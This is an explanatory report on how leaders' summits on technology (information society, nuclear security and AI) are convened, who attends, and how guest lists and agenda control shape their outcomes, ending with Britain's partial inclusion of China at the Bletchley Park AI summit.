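# Leaders' summits on emerging technology: how they are convened, and how uncertain attendance and agendas limit what they achieve

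## What a leaders' summit is and what it can produce

A leaders' summit is a meeting intended for heads of state or government, regardless of who attends in the end. The word entered diplomacy in 1950, when Winston Churchill suggested a "parley at the summit" between Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, according to Tara Sonenshine's *A former Clinton and Obama diplomat pulls back the curtain* (2023). Some summits are held regularly, such as those of the Group of Seven, the Group of 20 and NATO, whose leaders meet in most years to discuss whatever is pressing. Others are called to address a single subject. A government or an organisation, the convener, decides that a problem needs more authority than the officials who normally handle it have, and asks leaders to come.

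The convener of a summit on a technology that crosses borders often starts with no membership list and no settled agenda. Officials then prepare for months without knowing which states will come, how senior their representatives will be, or what text their leaders will have to approve.

### Three series of summits on technology

Governments have held three such series since 2003. The World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations meeting in two parts, covered how to spread telecommunications and the internet to poorer countries and who should govern the internet. President Barack Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits to keep terrorists from obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two materials from which a nuclear bomb can be made. Britain began the series on artificial intelligence in 2023.

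| Summit | Dates | Host | States represented | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information society, Geneva | 10–12 December 2003 | Switzerland | 175 | State a common political will and lay foundations for an information society open to all |
| Information society, Tunis | 16–18 November 2005 | Tunisia | 174 | Carry out the Geneva plan; agree on internet governance, financing and follow-up |
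| Nuclear security, Washington | 12–13 April 2010 | United States | 47 | Secure vulnerable nuclear material |
| Nuclear security, Seoul | 26–27 March 2012 | South Korea | 53 | Continue that work; add radioactive sources and the link between security and safety |
| Nuclear security, The Hague | 24–25 March 2014 | Netherlands | 53 | Reduce stockpiles, secure what remains, improve cooperation |
| Nuclear security, Washington | 31 March–1 April 2016 | United States | 52 | Pass the work to permanent institutions |
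| AI, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 | Identify the risks of the most advanced AI and respond to them jointly |
| AI, Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | 10 in the leaders' session; 27 behind the ministers' statement | Promote safety, innovation and inclusion |
| AI, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | More than 100 | Direct AI to the public interest; discuss work, innovation, trust and governance |
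| AI, New Delhi | February 2026 | India | More than 100 | Apply AI to development and widen access to it |

The information society figures come from *About WSIS*, by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that led the preparations. The nuclear security figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, and the drop to 52 in 2016 is due to Russia's absence. The AI figures are less exact. The Bletchley Park figure counts the states that signed the declaration, and the Paris and New Delhi figures are round numbers.

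A state is represented if it sends a delegation, even one led by a junior minister. The number of leaders present is usually much smaller than the number of states represented, and official accounts often confuse the two. Fewer than a third of the 175 countries represented in Geneva sent a leader. ITU counted "nearly 50" heads of state, heads of government and vice-presidents combined. A month earlier, ITU's *Global Leaders Back Summit* (2003) had announced that 56 heads of state or government were committed to coming. For Tunis, the United Nations' *World Summit Hailed as Resounding Success* (2005) reports 46 leaders, including crown princes and vice-presidents.

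Attendance figures for the nuclear security summits have the same problem. The Nuclear Security Summit's *About NSS* page says that "nearly fifty heads of state" gathered in Washington in 2010, but the Arms Control Association puts the number at 38 of 47. Counting the titles in the White House's *World Leaders and Heads of Delegation Attending the Nuclear Security Summit* gives 37, and the difference is probably a borderline case such as Indonesia's vice-president or the crown prince of Abu Dhabi. Tariq Rauf's *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security* puts 53 heads of state and government at The Hague in 2014, but about twenty of the 53 states sent somebody else, including Russia, which sent its foreign minister. The Nuclear Security Summit's *2014* page gives "58 world leaders", a number that counts every head of delegation and the officials who represented four international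 organisations. A list of names and titles is a more reliable record of whether leaders came than the headline number.

### What leaders can and cannot do

Ministers or ambassadors could hold most of these meetings more cheaply, so the case for involving leaders rests on a few powers that their subordinates lack. The first is the power to overrule their own ministries. Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations for all four nuclear security summits, writes in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that leaders were needed because specialists already understood how to secure nuclear material, but governments lacked the political will to take hard and often expensive decisions. For example, if a research reactor runs on highly enriched uranium, the scientists may want to keep their fuel and the finance ministry may not want to pay for a conversion. The foreign ministry, which has promised the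 conversion abroad, commands neither of them, but a president or prime minister can usually settle the matter. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, thought that leaders at the Hague summit had come to see nuclear security as their own responsibility, one they could no more delegate than the chief executive of a nuclear power company could.

Leaders can also trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another, while a nuclear regulator can bargain only over nuclear regulation. When Obama met President Hu Jintao of China on the first day of the 2010 summit, they discussed the world economy and Iran for ninety minutes, and China agreed to work with the United States on a UN sanctions resolution. But leaders who can discuss anything may prefer to discuss something other than the convener's topic. The Group of Seven held an emergency meeting on Russia's annexation of Crimea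 during the first evening of the nuclear summit in The Hague.

A summit also sets a deadline and puts a leader's prestige behind the negotiations. Officials can let talks drift for years, but a date in a president's diary is hard to move, and few leaders like to arrive with nothing to announce. Holgate says that Obama's "star power" drew in leaders who did not see nuclear terrorism as a top concern and helped to extract pledges from them. She adds that many of those pledges followed long persuasion by US embassies and senior officials, who offered technical help or political encouragement. Obama's presence gave the staff a goal to work towards but did not replace their work.

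It is harder to say how much of the result depended on leaders. Holgate ran the process, so she has reason to think well of it. Later events give her view some support. The leaders stopped meeting in 2016, and at the 2024 ministerial meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that deals with nuclear security, delegations could not agree on a final statement. But relations between the major powers had also worsened in those years, as she points out, and a fifth summit might have failed in the same way.

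Leaders cannot draft technical text in a day or two. If 53 heads of delegation speak for ten minutes each, they use up almost nine hours, which is most of the working time in a two-day meeting. They usually cannot ratify a treaty either, because in most countries a legislature has to consent first. In 2005, states agreed an amendment that widened the main treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material. Leaders in Seoul in 2012 said they would seek to bring the amendment into force by 2014, and fifteen states promised to ratify it. It entered into force in May 2016.

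### From the idea to the follow-up

Most summits go through the same steps, at very different speeds. Obama proposed his summit in a speech in Prague in April 2009, and the leaders met a year later. According to ITU, the information society summit began with a proposal from Tunisia, which ITU's member states took up at their 1998 conference in Minneapolis. In 2001 ITU's council chose the two-part format. The UN General Assembly then endorsed it in a resolution that, according to Digital Watch's *World Summit on the Information Society* (2002), called for a summit "at the highest possible level". Leaders met in Geneva five years after the Minneapolis conference.

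Next the convener decides what the meeting is for and whom to invite. After Holgate joined the White House staff in August 2009, her group working on the Nuclear Security Summit first asked what outcomes would justify bringing national leaders together, and chose about 50 countries with that question in mind. Organisers of a UN summit have less to decide about invitations, because every member state may attend.

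Preparation is the long middle stage. In the nuclear series, each leader appointed a sherpa, a senior official who could speak for that leader and make the rest of the government follow through, and a deputy called a sous-sherpa. Holgate recalls that many of the sherpas' meetings dealt with speaking order, delegation size and seating, while the sous-sherpas worked on the draft communiqué, the national pledges and a shared understanding of the threat. For the summit in The Hague, these officials first met in Istanbul in November 2012, sixteen months before their leaders did. At the United Nations, a preparatory committee open to all member states does the drafting.

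Other people work alongside the negotiators. The convener's embassies explain the plan to suspicious governments and ask for pledges. Many diplomats feared that the nuclear summit would compete with existing institutions, so Holgate's team briefed the embassies in Washington and went to IAEA meetings. A secretariat handles documents and registration. The information society summit had one at ITU and another in each host country, with a committee above them to coordinate the UN agencies. Sonenshine describes advance teams who prepare a president's travel, protocol officers who time handshakes for cameras, and hundreds of US officials who write briefing papers for every minute of the meeting.

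The meeting is mostly formal. The Tunis agenda, which ITU published in the summit's report, began with the election of officers and the check of delegates' credentials, continued with the preparatory committee's report, a general debate and round tables, and ended with the adoption of the final documents. The nuclear summits were smaller and less formal. In Seoul, the leaders reviewed progress over a working dinner and spent the next day in two plenary sessions with a working lunch between them. In The Hague, they also worked through an imaginary incident with a radioactive device. Sonenshine attributes much of any summit's value to the small closed meetings held alongside it, where leaders can watch each other's faces and need not rely on memos.

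At the end the leaders adopt a communiqué, which some summits call a declaration. Officials then take over again to handle the follow-up. After the Tunis summit, for example, ITU had to bring together the organisations that would look after each of the eleven strands of the Geneva plan, and the General Assembly was to review the whole effort in 2015.

### The possible products

A treaty is the most demanding agreement leaders can sign, and none of the ten summits in the table produced one. When a summit does end in a treaty, negotiators have nearly always finished the text beforehand. Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev of Russia signed New START in Prague four days before the 2010 nuclear summit opened. The treaty, which limited their countries' long-range nuclear weapons, took effect only in February 2011, after both legislatures had approved it.

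Summits usually produce a communiqué. It is weak because every participant must agree to the text, so any one of them can strike out a sentence. The Belfer Center notes that every country at The Hague had a veto, which kept a great deal out of the text. The Arms Control Association calls the recommendations in the nuclear communiqués voluntary and caveated.

States at the nuclear summits got around the veto in two ways. A house gift is a pledge one state makes about its own conduct. Norway, for example, promised $3.3 million to the IAEA's nuclear security fund in 2010 without needing any other state's consent. A gift basket is a joint pledge by a group of willing states. The first thirteen were presented in Seoul, including one in which 23 states undertook to build a network of nuclear security training centres. Both devices let willing states act without waiting for the others, but they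 don't commit reluctant states to anything, which matters a good deal if those states hold the most dangerous material.

Leaders can also create a new body. In Tunis they asked the UN Secretary-General to convene an Internet Governance Forum, a regular discussion open to governments, companies and civil society. They could agree on it partly because they gave it so little power. The forum has no oversight function and no part in the daily running of the internet. Finally, leaders can schedule another meeting. In Washington in 2010 Obama announced that South Korea would host the next summit. This gave every government that had made a pledge a date on which its peers would ask about it, and in Seoul all the states that had attended in 2010 submitted progress reports.

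These products differ in legal force. A binding commitment is an obligation under international law, usually in a treaty that states have signed and ratified, though the UN Security Council can also impose one. Holgate calls the Council's Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, "the only global, binding requirement that states secure their nuclear material". A political commitment is a public promise that creates no legal obligation. In their communiqué, the leaders who met in Washington in 2016 resolved to carry out five action plans "on a voluntary basis" (GovInfo, 2016).

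A voluntary commitment can be more precise than a legally binding one. Resolution 1540 is binding, but it requires "appropriate effective" protection and leaves each state to judge what that means. Ukraine's house gift of 2010 had no legal force, but it committed the country to removing half of its highly enriched uranium by the end of the year and the rest later. Ukraine had removed all of it by the Seoul summit.

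## Choosing who convenes the summit and in which forum

There are three ways to get leaders to discuss a technology. The United Nations can hold a summit open to every member state. One government can call an ad hoc summit and invite whom it likes. Or the subject can go on the agenda of a meeting that leaders already attend, such as the Group of Seven, the Group of 20 or the European Council, where the leaders of the European Union's member states meet.

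### A United Nations summit

The main argument for the United Nations is that it excludes nobody. The internet reaches every country, and a government that had no part in writing a text has little reason to follow it. The UN also has agencies that can carry on the work after the summit. But many governments and agencies must agree before preparations can start.

Tunisia proposed the World Summit on the Information Society in November 1998, and it opened five years later. UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, had been considering a similar summit, but its political conflict with the United States made it a poor sponsor, according to ICANNWiki, an online encyclopedia of internet governance. Tunisia's first draft proposed a summit on information technology, which clearly fell within the field of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The final version, Resolution 73, referred to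 the information society as a whole, which brought in the rest of the UN system.

Resolution 73 instructed ITU's secretary-general to raise the question of a summit with a committee of the heads of UN agencies and to report back. According to ITU, the secretary-general reported in 1999 that the committee liked the idea and that most of the other agencies wanted a part in it. ITU's council decided on 28 July 2000 to go ahead, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly endorses the holding of WSIS* dates the council's approval of a summit in two phases to June 2001. The General Assembly endorsed the summit on 21 December 2001.

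Holding a UN summit in two phases was new. ICANNWiki explains that Tunisia and Switzerland had both offered to host, and the two-phase format meant the council did not have to turn either down. It also allowed the Geneva phase to focus on principles and the Tunis phase on practice. When states could not agree in Geneva on who should govern the internet, they could postpone the question to Tunis. But the format also required two rounds of preparation, and leaders had to travel twice.

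The Assembly's endorsement turned an ITU project into a summit of the whole UN. In Resolution 56/183, the Assembly recommended a preparatory committee open to all states, which would define the agenda, finish the draft declaration and plan of action, and decide how companies and civil society could take part. It also asked the UN Secretary-General to inform every head of state and government about the summit, which had a date and a city but not yet an agenda.

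The resolution did not provide a budget either, but invited voluntary contributions to a trust fund at ITU, partly to help delegates from developing countries attend. The secretariat at ITU drew its staff from governments, UN agencies, companies and civil society, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Presentation of the World Summit on the Information Society*.

### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

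The United Nations has since used its universal membership to address artificial intelligence, though in a lighter form. In September 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they decided to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. Negotiations over the terms began in January 2025. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that a draft resolution published that June explicitly stated that it did not cover military AI.

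The final terms, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), are modest. The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alongside UN meetings already planned, and its secretariat must work within existing resources. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. Because the summary is the co-chairs' own, no government can veto its wording, but it doesn't commit governments to anything.

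The first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was not a leaders' summit. Two ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, chaired it, and the United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office. The co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, gives figures of nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, write that all 193 member states sat at the same table, but that figure better describes who was invited than who attended. The co-chairs' count of delegations is probably the safest figure to use.

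Six months of consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the United Nations (2026). Only governments ranked capacity-building first, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills and computing power that AI requires. Most of the other groups, which included companies and civil society, put safety first, Tanner and colleagues report. The statements in Geneva followed the same pattern. EJIL: Talk! found that access to AI was the only recurring theme that suited the UN's mandate and might lead to commitments. The statements contained very little about where states could deal with AI as a threat to peace or security.

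The membership largely explains this. The scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The other 191 member states share roughly 10%, so most of them have more to gain from discussing access than from discussing how to restrain a technology they do not build. Access is a legitimate subject, but if a convener is mainly concerned with the most powerful systems, a universal forum may spend most of its time on something else.

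Opinions of the Dialogue's first session vary. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary recommends the United Nations as a distinctive place to convene because of its universal membership, though a UN document could be expected to favour the UN. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion that July in which more than one participant saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The second session, in 2027, will be a harder test because its co-chairs must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

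### A summit called by one government

A single government can skip most of these steps. *The 2010 Nuclear Security Summit at Washington* (Gill, 2020) attributes the idea of a nuclear security summit to President Obama himself. Very little existed beyond his promise when Holgate joined the White House staff in August 2009, four months after Obama's speech in Prague. She received "a thin file labeled 'NSS'" and the job of designing the initiative.

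Her group first asked which outcomes would justify convening "presidents, prime ministers, and kings", and the answer largely determined the forum. The group wanted political will, so it needed the leaders of countries with nuclear material or facilities. The United Nations would have been the natural place to seek a new treaty for every country. Obama preferred a limited gathering of states with a real interest in the subject, so that the leaders could talk seriously. Holgate says this meant working outside the existing multilateral structures, which also let the Americans design their own procedure and avoid some of the UN's "negotiating pitfalls".

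She does not list the pitfalls, but control of the agenda was probably one. Any member state can propose a subject in a UN preparatory committee. Holgate complains that some non-aligned states, which belong to neither the Western nor the Russian camp, believe that nuclear disarmament would remove the danger of nuclear terrorism. In an open committee, they could have asked to put disarmament on the agenda, and the talks might have stalled over it. The United States could refuse such requests in its own process. Sethi (2020), in *Learning Lessons From the Nuclear Security Summit Process*, says that Washington kept disarmament and non-proliferation out, and credits this with the summits' success. The format was also flexible enough to add members and subjects later.

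The ad hoc route made other governments suspicious. According to Gill, who took part as India's sherpa, many participants were sceptical of American intentions at the start. Some diplomats feared that the summit would compete with existing bodies. The designers answered that it would create no rival organisation and would send money, political backing and tasks to those bodies.

The record mostly supports the view that the nuclear security summits strengthened existing institutions. Gill reports that the IAEA's nuclear security work gained new funding from the 2010 summit, and that the agency's guidelines on physical protection became the standard for judging whether a state met its duties under Resolution 1540. The IAEA held its first ministerial meeting on nuclear security in 2013, after two summits. In 2016 the leaders gave their five action plans to five existing bodies, including the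 IAEA and Interpol. Gill and Holgate both helped to run the process, but these events can be checked, and it is hard to find an institution that the summits weakened.

The weakness of this approach became clear when the summits ended and handed their work back to five organisations whose procedures the designers had wanted to avoid. Naomi Egel of the Council on Foreign Relations, who admired the summits, warned in April 2016 that political jockeying at the United Nations and the IAEA already threatened many worthwhile initiatives. She added that the five organisations would need more money for their new tasks.

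An ad hoc summit also depends on its convener. Sethi notes that the nuclear summit series was lucky in its timing, because relations between the great powers were good enough to allow it and their leaders got on reasonably well. The series ended with Obama's second term. A smaller or less powerful country can copy the procedure, but it will find it harder to interest fifty governments in a subject because its own president cares about it.

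### A place on the agenda of a standing group

The members of a standing group have already agreed to meet regularly, their leaders keep the dates free, and experienced sherpas are in place. (The nuclear summits borrowed the sherpa role and its name from the G7 and G20.) A technology can therefore be discussed by leaders who would have come anyway, but getting enough of their time is difficult because it has to compete with wars, trade and other events of the month.

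European Council President António Costa set aside a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin in November 2026 for AI. In his invitation letter, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026* (2026), he argued that the pace of AI development called for "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level". By the time the leaders arrived, Ukraine had become a second major topic, according to Dunya News' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* (2026).

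The chair of a group has a good deal of power over what leaders spend time on. When France hosted the G7 at Évian in June 2026, it seated the leaders at a working lunch with executives from AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The leaders adopted nine declarations, one of which called for a safer digital space for minors. But Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own voluntary scheme for AI developers, although the group had updated the scheme's reporting framework only a month before.

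The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026) lists growth, energy and technology as the three themes of the summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. But in July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who thought that the US government was stripping the agenda of substance and treating the summit mainly as a setting for a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. If they are right, the official themes are a poor guide to how long leaders will spend on each topic.

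Participation in a group's summits can change from one meeting to the next. South Africa, a founding member of the G20, has no place at the Miami meeting, according to Menéndez in *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*. Chairs can also add guests, as France did at Évian with India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. But a group's core membership is hard to change and may not suit the technology. China, which has the second-largest share of the computing power, is not a member of the G7, so a G7 text on advanced AI leaves it out.

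### How the AI summits pass from host to host

The AI summits began as ad hoc meetings and became a series, but not a standing group. They have no charter or permanent secretariat, and each summit depends on a government volunteering to host it. At Bletchley Park in 2023, South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller meeting within about six months, and France agreed to host the next full summit.

Successive hosts have often worked together, as Britain and South Korea did in 2024 and France and India in 2025. This gives the incoming host some experience of the work but does not oblige it to keep the old agenda. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit, and the stated purposes moved from the risks of the most advanced systems towards investment, development and access. The next summit is in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister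 calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

This arrangement helps a series outlast the leader who started it, whereas the nuclear series began and ended with the same president. The AI summits continued after Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who called the Bletchley Park summit, left office in July 2024, partly because each new host could shape the meeting around its own priorities. The disadvantage is that a government that made a safety promise at one summit may find that the next host wants to discuss something else.

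### How long the preparations take

The time between decision and meeting differs greatly between the routes. Because "decision" can mean several things, the times in the table run from the first public commitment to hold the meeting or, for the information society summit, from the conference that first proposed it.

| Meeting | Starting point | Opening | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information society, Geneva | ITU conference, November 1998 | 10 December 2003 | 61 |
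| Nuclear security, Washington | Obama's Prague speech, April 2009 | 12 April 2010 | 12 |
| Nuclear security, Seoul | Announcement in Washington, April 2010 | 26 March 2012 | 23 |
| AI, Bletchley Park | Sunak's announcement, June 2023 | 1 November 2023 | 5 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI, Geneva | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | 6 July 2026 | 21 |

The General Assembly endorsed the Geneva summit 37 months into 61 months of preparation. Officials spent those 37 months deciding whether to hold the summit, under whose authority and where, and the remaining two years on substance. Resolution 56/183 outlined a schedule of preparatory meetings in the first half of 2002, regional meetings in the second half, and more preparatory meetings in 2003. This schedule gave countries with small foreign ministries a chance to take part in the drafting, without which a UN summit's universal membership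 would mean little.

The first nuclear summit had a fifth of that time, and in practice less, since Holgate's group had only eight months to prepare. That was too short to invent and negotiate much, but eight months can be enough to finish work already under way. Gill says that projects which had lingered for years "were quickly completed" around the summit, including an agreement with Russia on disposing of plutonium and the conversion of a Mexican facility away from highly enriched uranium. A convener with little time would do well to look for similar half-finished projects.

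The 23 months between the Washington and Seoul summits gave states time to carry out the promises they had made in Washington and report on them. A long gap also leaves more time for events to intervene. After the nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, the organisers added the connection between safety and security to the Seoul agenda.

Britain had about five months to prepare the Bletchley Park summit. That was long enough for 28 states to agree on a declaration about the risks of advanced AI, but would not have been long enough for a treaty or a drafting process open to the whole world. The UN Dialogue had 21 months, about four times as long, and produced a non-binding summary. The General Assembly adopted the terms of the meeting only after 11 of those months had passed.

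## Drawing up the guest list

Every member state may attend a United Nations summit, but the convener of any other summit has to draw up a guest list. A short list, limited to the states that control most of the technology, makes the meeting easier to manage, while a long one gives more governments a reason to accept the result.

### Coverage and the case for a short list

In *Minilateralism* (2009), the journalist Moisés Naím made the best-known case for short guest lists. He argued that governments should stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree and instead invite "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". He called this the "magic number" and said it varies with the problem.

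*New Multilateralism* (2021) credits the word "minilateralism" to the political economist Miles Kahler, who used it in 1992. It traces the Group of Seven to a 1975 meeting of Western leaders at the château of Rambouillet, near Paris. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2007), the French hosts wanted only as many people as would fit in the château's library, but the group soon outgrew it.

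Naím's argument rests on coverage, the share of a technology, material or activity that the participating states control. A few states often account for most of it:

| What is measured | States | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| World economy | The G20 | 85% |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 20 | 75% |
| AIDS-related deaths | 19 | Nearly two thirds |
| Weapons-usable nuclear material | About 50 | More than 98% |
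| Computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers | 2 | About 90% |

The first three rows are Naím's figures from 2009. The nuclear figure is Holgate's, and the last figure, for the United States and China together, is an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI.

Naím's formula, the smallest number of states for the largest impact, does not give a convener a clear stopping point, because almost every extra state adds a little coverage. The guest list also depends on what the convener measures. If the measure is computing power, a summit on advanced AI needs only two guests, the United States and China. But the machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands, and most of those chips come from Taiwan, which no convener can easily seat beside China.

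A longer guest list makes it harder to agree on a text that everyone must approve. Suppose each state has a 2% chance of objecting to a given sentence and decides independently. Twenty states would then all accept the sentence 67% of the time, 53 states 34% of the time and 193 states only 2% of the time. Real governments often object in blocs, which makes the decline less steep, but a sentence that 193 governments accept is still likely to be bland.

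### What a small group gives up

Naím expected the countries left out to call his approach undemocratic, and they have. The Carnegie Council (2013) summarised the usual reply that an undemocratic deal on something as serious as climate change is better than no deal. That reply is reasonable if the small group can solve the problem alone, but much weaker if the group will later need the cooperation of the states it left out.

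A text written by fifty governments does not legally bind the other 140 or so, and they are less likely to follow it by choice if they resent how the fifty were picked. Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009) complained that Naím and those who responded to him had almost ignored legality and what makes a norm binding.

A coverage figure can also leave out states that matter. Holgate points out that nuclear material travels by land and sea through countries that own none of it, and that it is only as secure as the weakest link. A transit country with poor border controls adds nothing to the 98%, but smugglers might move material through it.

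Naím's solution was to let a small group write the deal and then open it to any country willing to follow the same rules. The nuclear security summits were close to a test of this approach.

### The nuclear invitation list

Gary Samore, who worked on the summits in the Obama White House, wanted to concentrate "on the countries that really count". He explained why in interviews for *The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit* (Matchett, 2018). He thought that only a few states mattered for nuclear security and that large multilateral meetings were less efficient. American officials feared that a bigger meeting would bring in spoilers and side issues, or fail to agree on anything of substance. Holgate's main reason for keeping the group small, described above, was that it could have a serious discussion.

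The organisers of the Nuclear Security Summit initially aimed for 25 states, according to Matchett. *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, puts the target at around 20. The list roughly doubled, to 47 in 2010 and 53 in 2012, partly because the organisers wanted to avoid criticism from governments they had left out.

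They also chose the guests for variety. Holgate told Matchett that the list deliberately mixed regions, ideologies, and countries with and without nuclear weapons or nuclear power, because diversity "would be a better way to explain the non-universality". Egypt and Brazil, for example, attended although both wanted more said about disarmament.

Most of this growth did little to widen coverage of nuclear material. Holgate counts 22 countries that hold highly enriched uranium or plutonium today. The number was higher in 2010, before several countries gave theirs up, but the largest holders would have fitted easily on a list of 25. The organisers added many of the remaining guests for legitimacy. CSIS argues that the compromise satisfied few governments, because fifty delegations were too many for an intimate discussion and made it harder to justify excluding anyone.

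The 98% figure describes what the guests owned, but the summits dealt with only part of that. Egel points out that the leaders concentrated on civilian stocks and said nothing about military ones, which make up roughly 83% of the world's fissile material. The share they discussed was therefore closer to 17%. A convener who quotes a coverage figure should say whether it measures what the guests own or what the summit will discuss.

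Washington did not invite Iran, Cuba or North Korea. North Korea had already tested two nuclear devices by 2010, so the summit lacked one of the states most likely to worry the others, though its stock was too small to change the percentage much. Matchett accepts there was a practical case for leaving out governments whose aims differed so sharply from Washington's, but she finds it harder to justify the absence of Portugal, Belarus and Bulgaria. According to CSIS, Bulgaria and others had wanted to come in 2010. Hungary, Denmark, Lithuania, Romania and Gabon did not get invitations until the second summit.

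A convener can also offer an invitation in exchange for a concession. In December 2010 Belarus promised to give up its highly enriched uranium, and the United States said it would welcome Belarus at the Seoul summit. Washington could make this offer only because it had not invited every country from the start. But the invitation was not enough to keep the arrangement going through a dispute about something else. Belarus suspended the arrangement in August 2011, after new American sanctions, and did not go to Seoul.

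### The backlash in Vienna

The summits' organisers wanted the IAEA, which is based in Vienna, to extend their work to countries that Washington had not invited. Most of those countries are IAEA members, and some objected. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and later the agency's director general, told a meeting held alongside the 2016 summit that "in Vienna we cannot mention the Nuclear Security Summit". If anyone did, he said, a delegation from outside "the club" would ask why it should take instructions from 53 countries.

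Matchett reports that several states blocked references to the summits in IAEA statements, even where other governments might have agreed on the substance. CSIS says the agency's ministerial statement of December 2016 was weak because states that had not attended the summits refused to build on their conclusions. Diplomats from participating countries learned to leave the word "summit" out of their proposals.

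Her most concrete evidence comes from three joint pledges, or gift baskets, which the participants turned into IAEA information circulars so that any member state could sign. Two years after the last summit, only one of the three had been signed by a state outside the summits. CSIS says none had, but Matchett's account is more specific. The circular most closely identified with the summits did worst, although its sponsors had campaigned hardest for it.

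The low numbers of signatures don't prove resentment, because a country without nuclear material has little reason to sign a promise about securing it, and a foreign ministry with more urgent business may not act within two years. But officials who promoted one circular reported that some countries hesitated because of where it had come from. Holgate and two diplomats from other countries also told Matchett that the backlash had complicated their work in Vienna. Holgate, who had helped to design the summits, had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm they did.

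Matchett also compares members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the major power blocs. Those invited to the summits, such as Egypt and Brazil (officially an observer in the movement), avoided strong criticism of them, while uninvited members led the criticism. The invitations may explain this difference, but Iran and Cuba had quarrelled with the United States for decades and would probably have criticised an American summit even if invited. Uninvited states with no such quarrel, such as Portugal or Bulgaria, would be a better test, but her article does not say how they behaved in Vienna.

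### Would open invitations have changed much?

Holgate estimated that only around ten more states would have joined if the invitations had been fully open. Matchett relies heavily on this estimate. If it is right, the organisers took on years of trouble in Vienna to keep the meeting to 53 delegations rather than about 63.

Ten more speeches of ten minutes each would have added only an hour and forty minutes. With the same 2% chance of an objection as before, a sentence's chance of surviving would have fallen from 34% to 28%. The most substantive promises did not need consensus, since willing states could make them without the rest. Matchett adds that the communiqués were already very general, so there was little left to dilute.

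But ten may be too low. The information society summit was open to everyone and drew 175 countries. Many governments would presumably have accepted an invitation to meet Obama in Washington, including some with no nuclear material and no pledge to make. Holgate was also estimating attendance at the summit as she had designed it, and an open summit might have attracted governments that wanted to change the design.

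Who the extra guests are matters more than how many there are. Ten states like Portugal would hardly have changed the negotiations, but one government determined to block the communiqué until it mentioned disarmament could have held up everything that needed consensus. So Matchett's argument is strong for the marginal cases, where the United States gained almost nothing by saying no. It is weaker for Iran, which an entirely open invitation would have admitted along with Portugal.

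### China at Bletchley Park

Britain faced a harder version of this choice in 2023. Any list for a summit on the most advanced AI had to include the United States, where the leading companies were. China was the next most important developer, but many British politicians trusted its government less than any other.

That September, the government confirmed it had invited China. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the field. In a speech a week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak acknowledged that some people wanted China kept out, but said a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. The reasoning is that a promise about dangerous systems is worth less if one of their main builders has not made it.

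Opponents of inviting China did not trust it. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that the Chinese government saw AI as a tool for state control and national security. Newspapers had also just reported that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. Prosecutors dropped the case two years later. Critics worried that China would learn about Western safety work and gain respectability while changing nothing at home.

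Sunak invited China to part of the summit. The government said beforehand that some sessions, meant for like-minded countries, might not be appropriate for China. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke on the first day, and China signed the declaration. On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, to discuss testing new models before release. Ten governments and the European Union supported the statement on testing that followed.

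This gave Britain China's endorsement of a broad text, but not of a more practical one. Critics could not easily say that China had gained access to the sensitive discussions, but the practical work covered less of the technology than the general statement did. Sunak thought testing was the best protection against dangerous models, yet the testing arrangement left out China, one of the two main developers.

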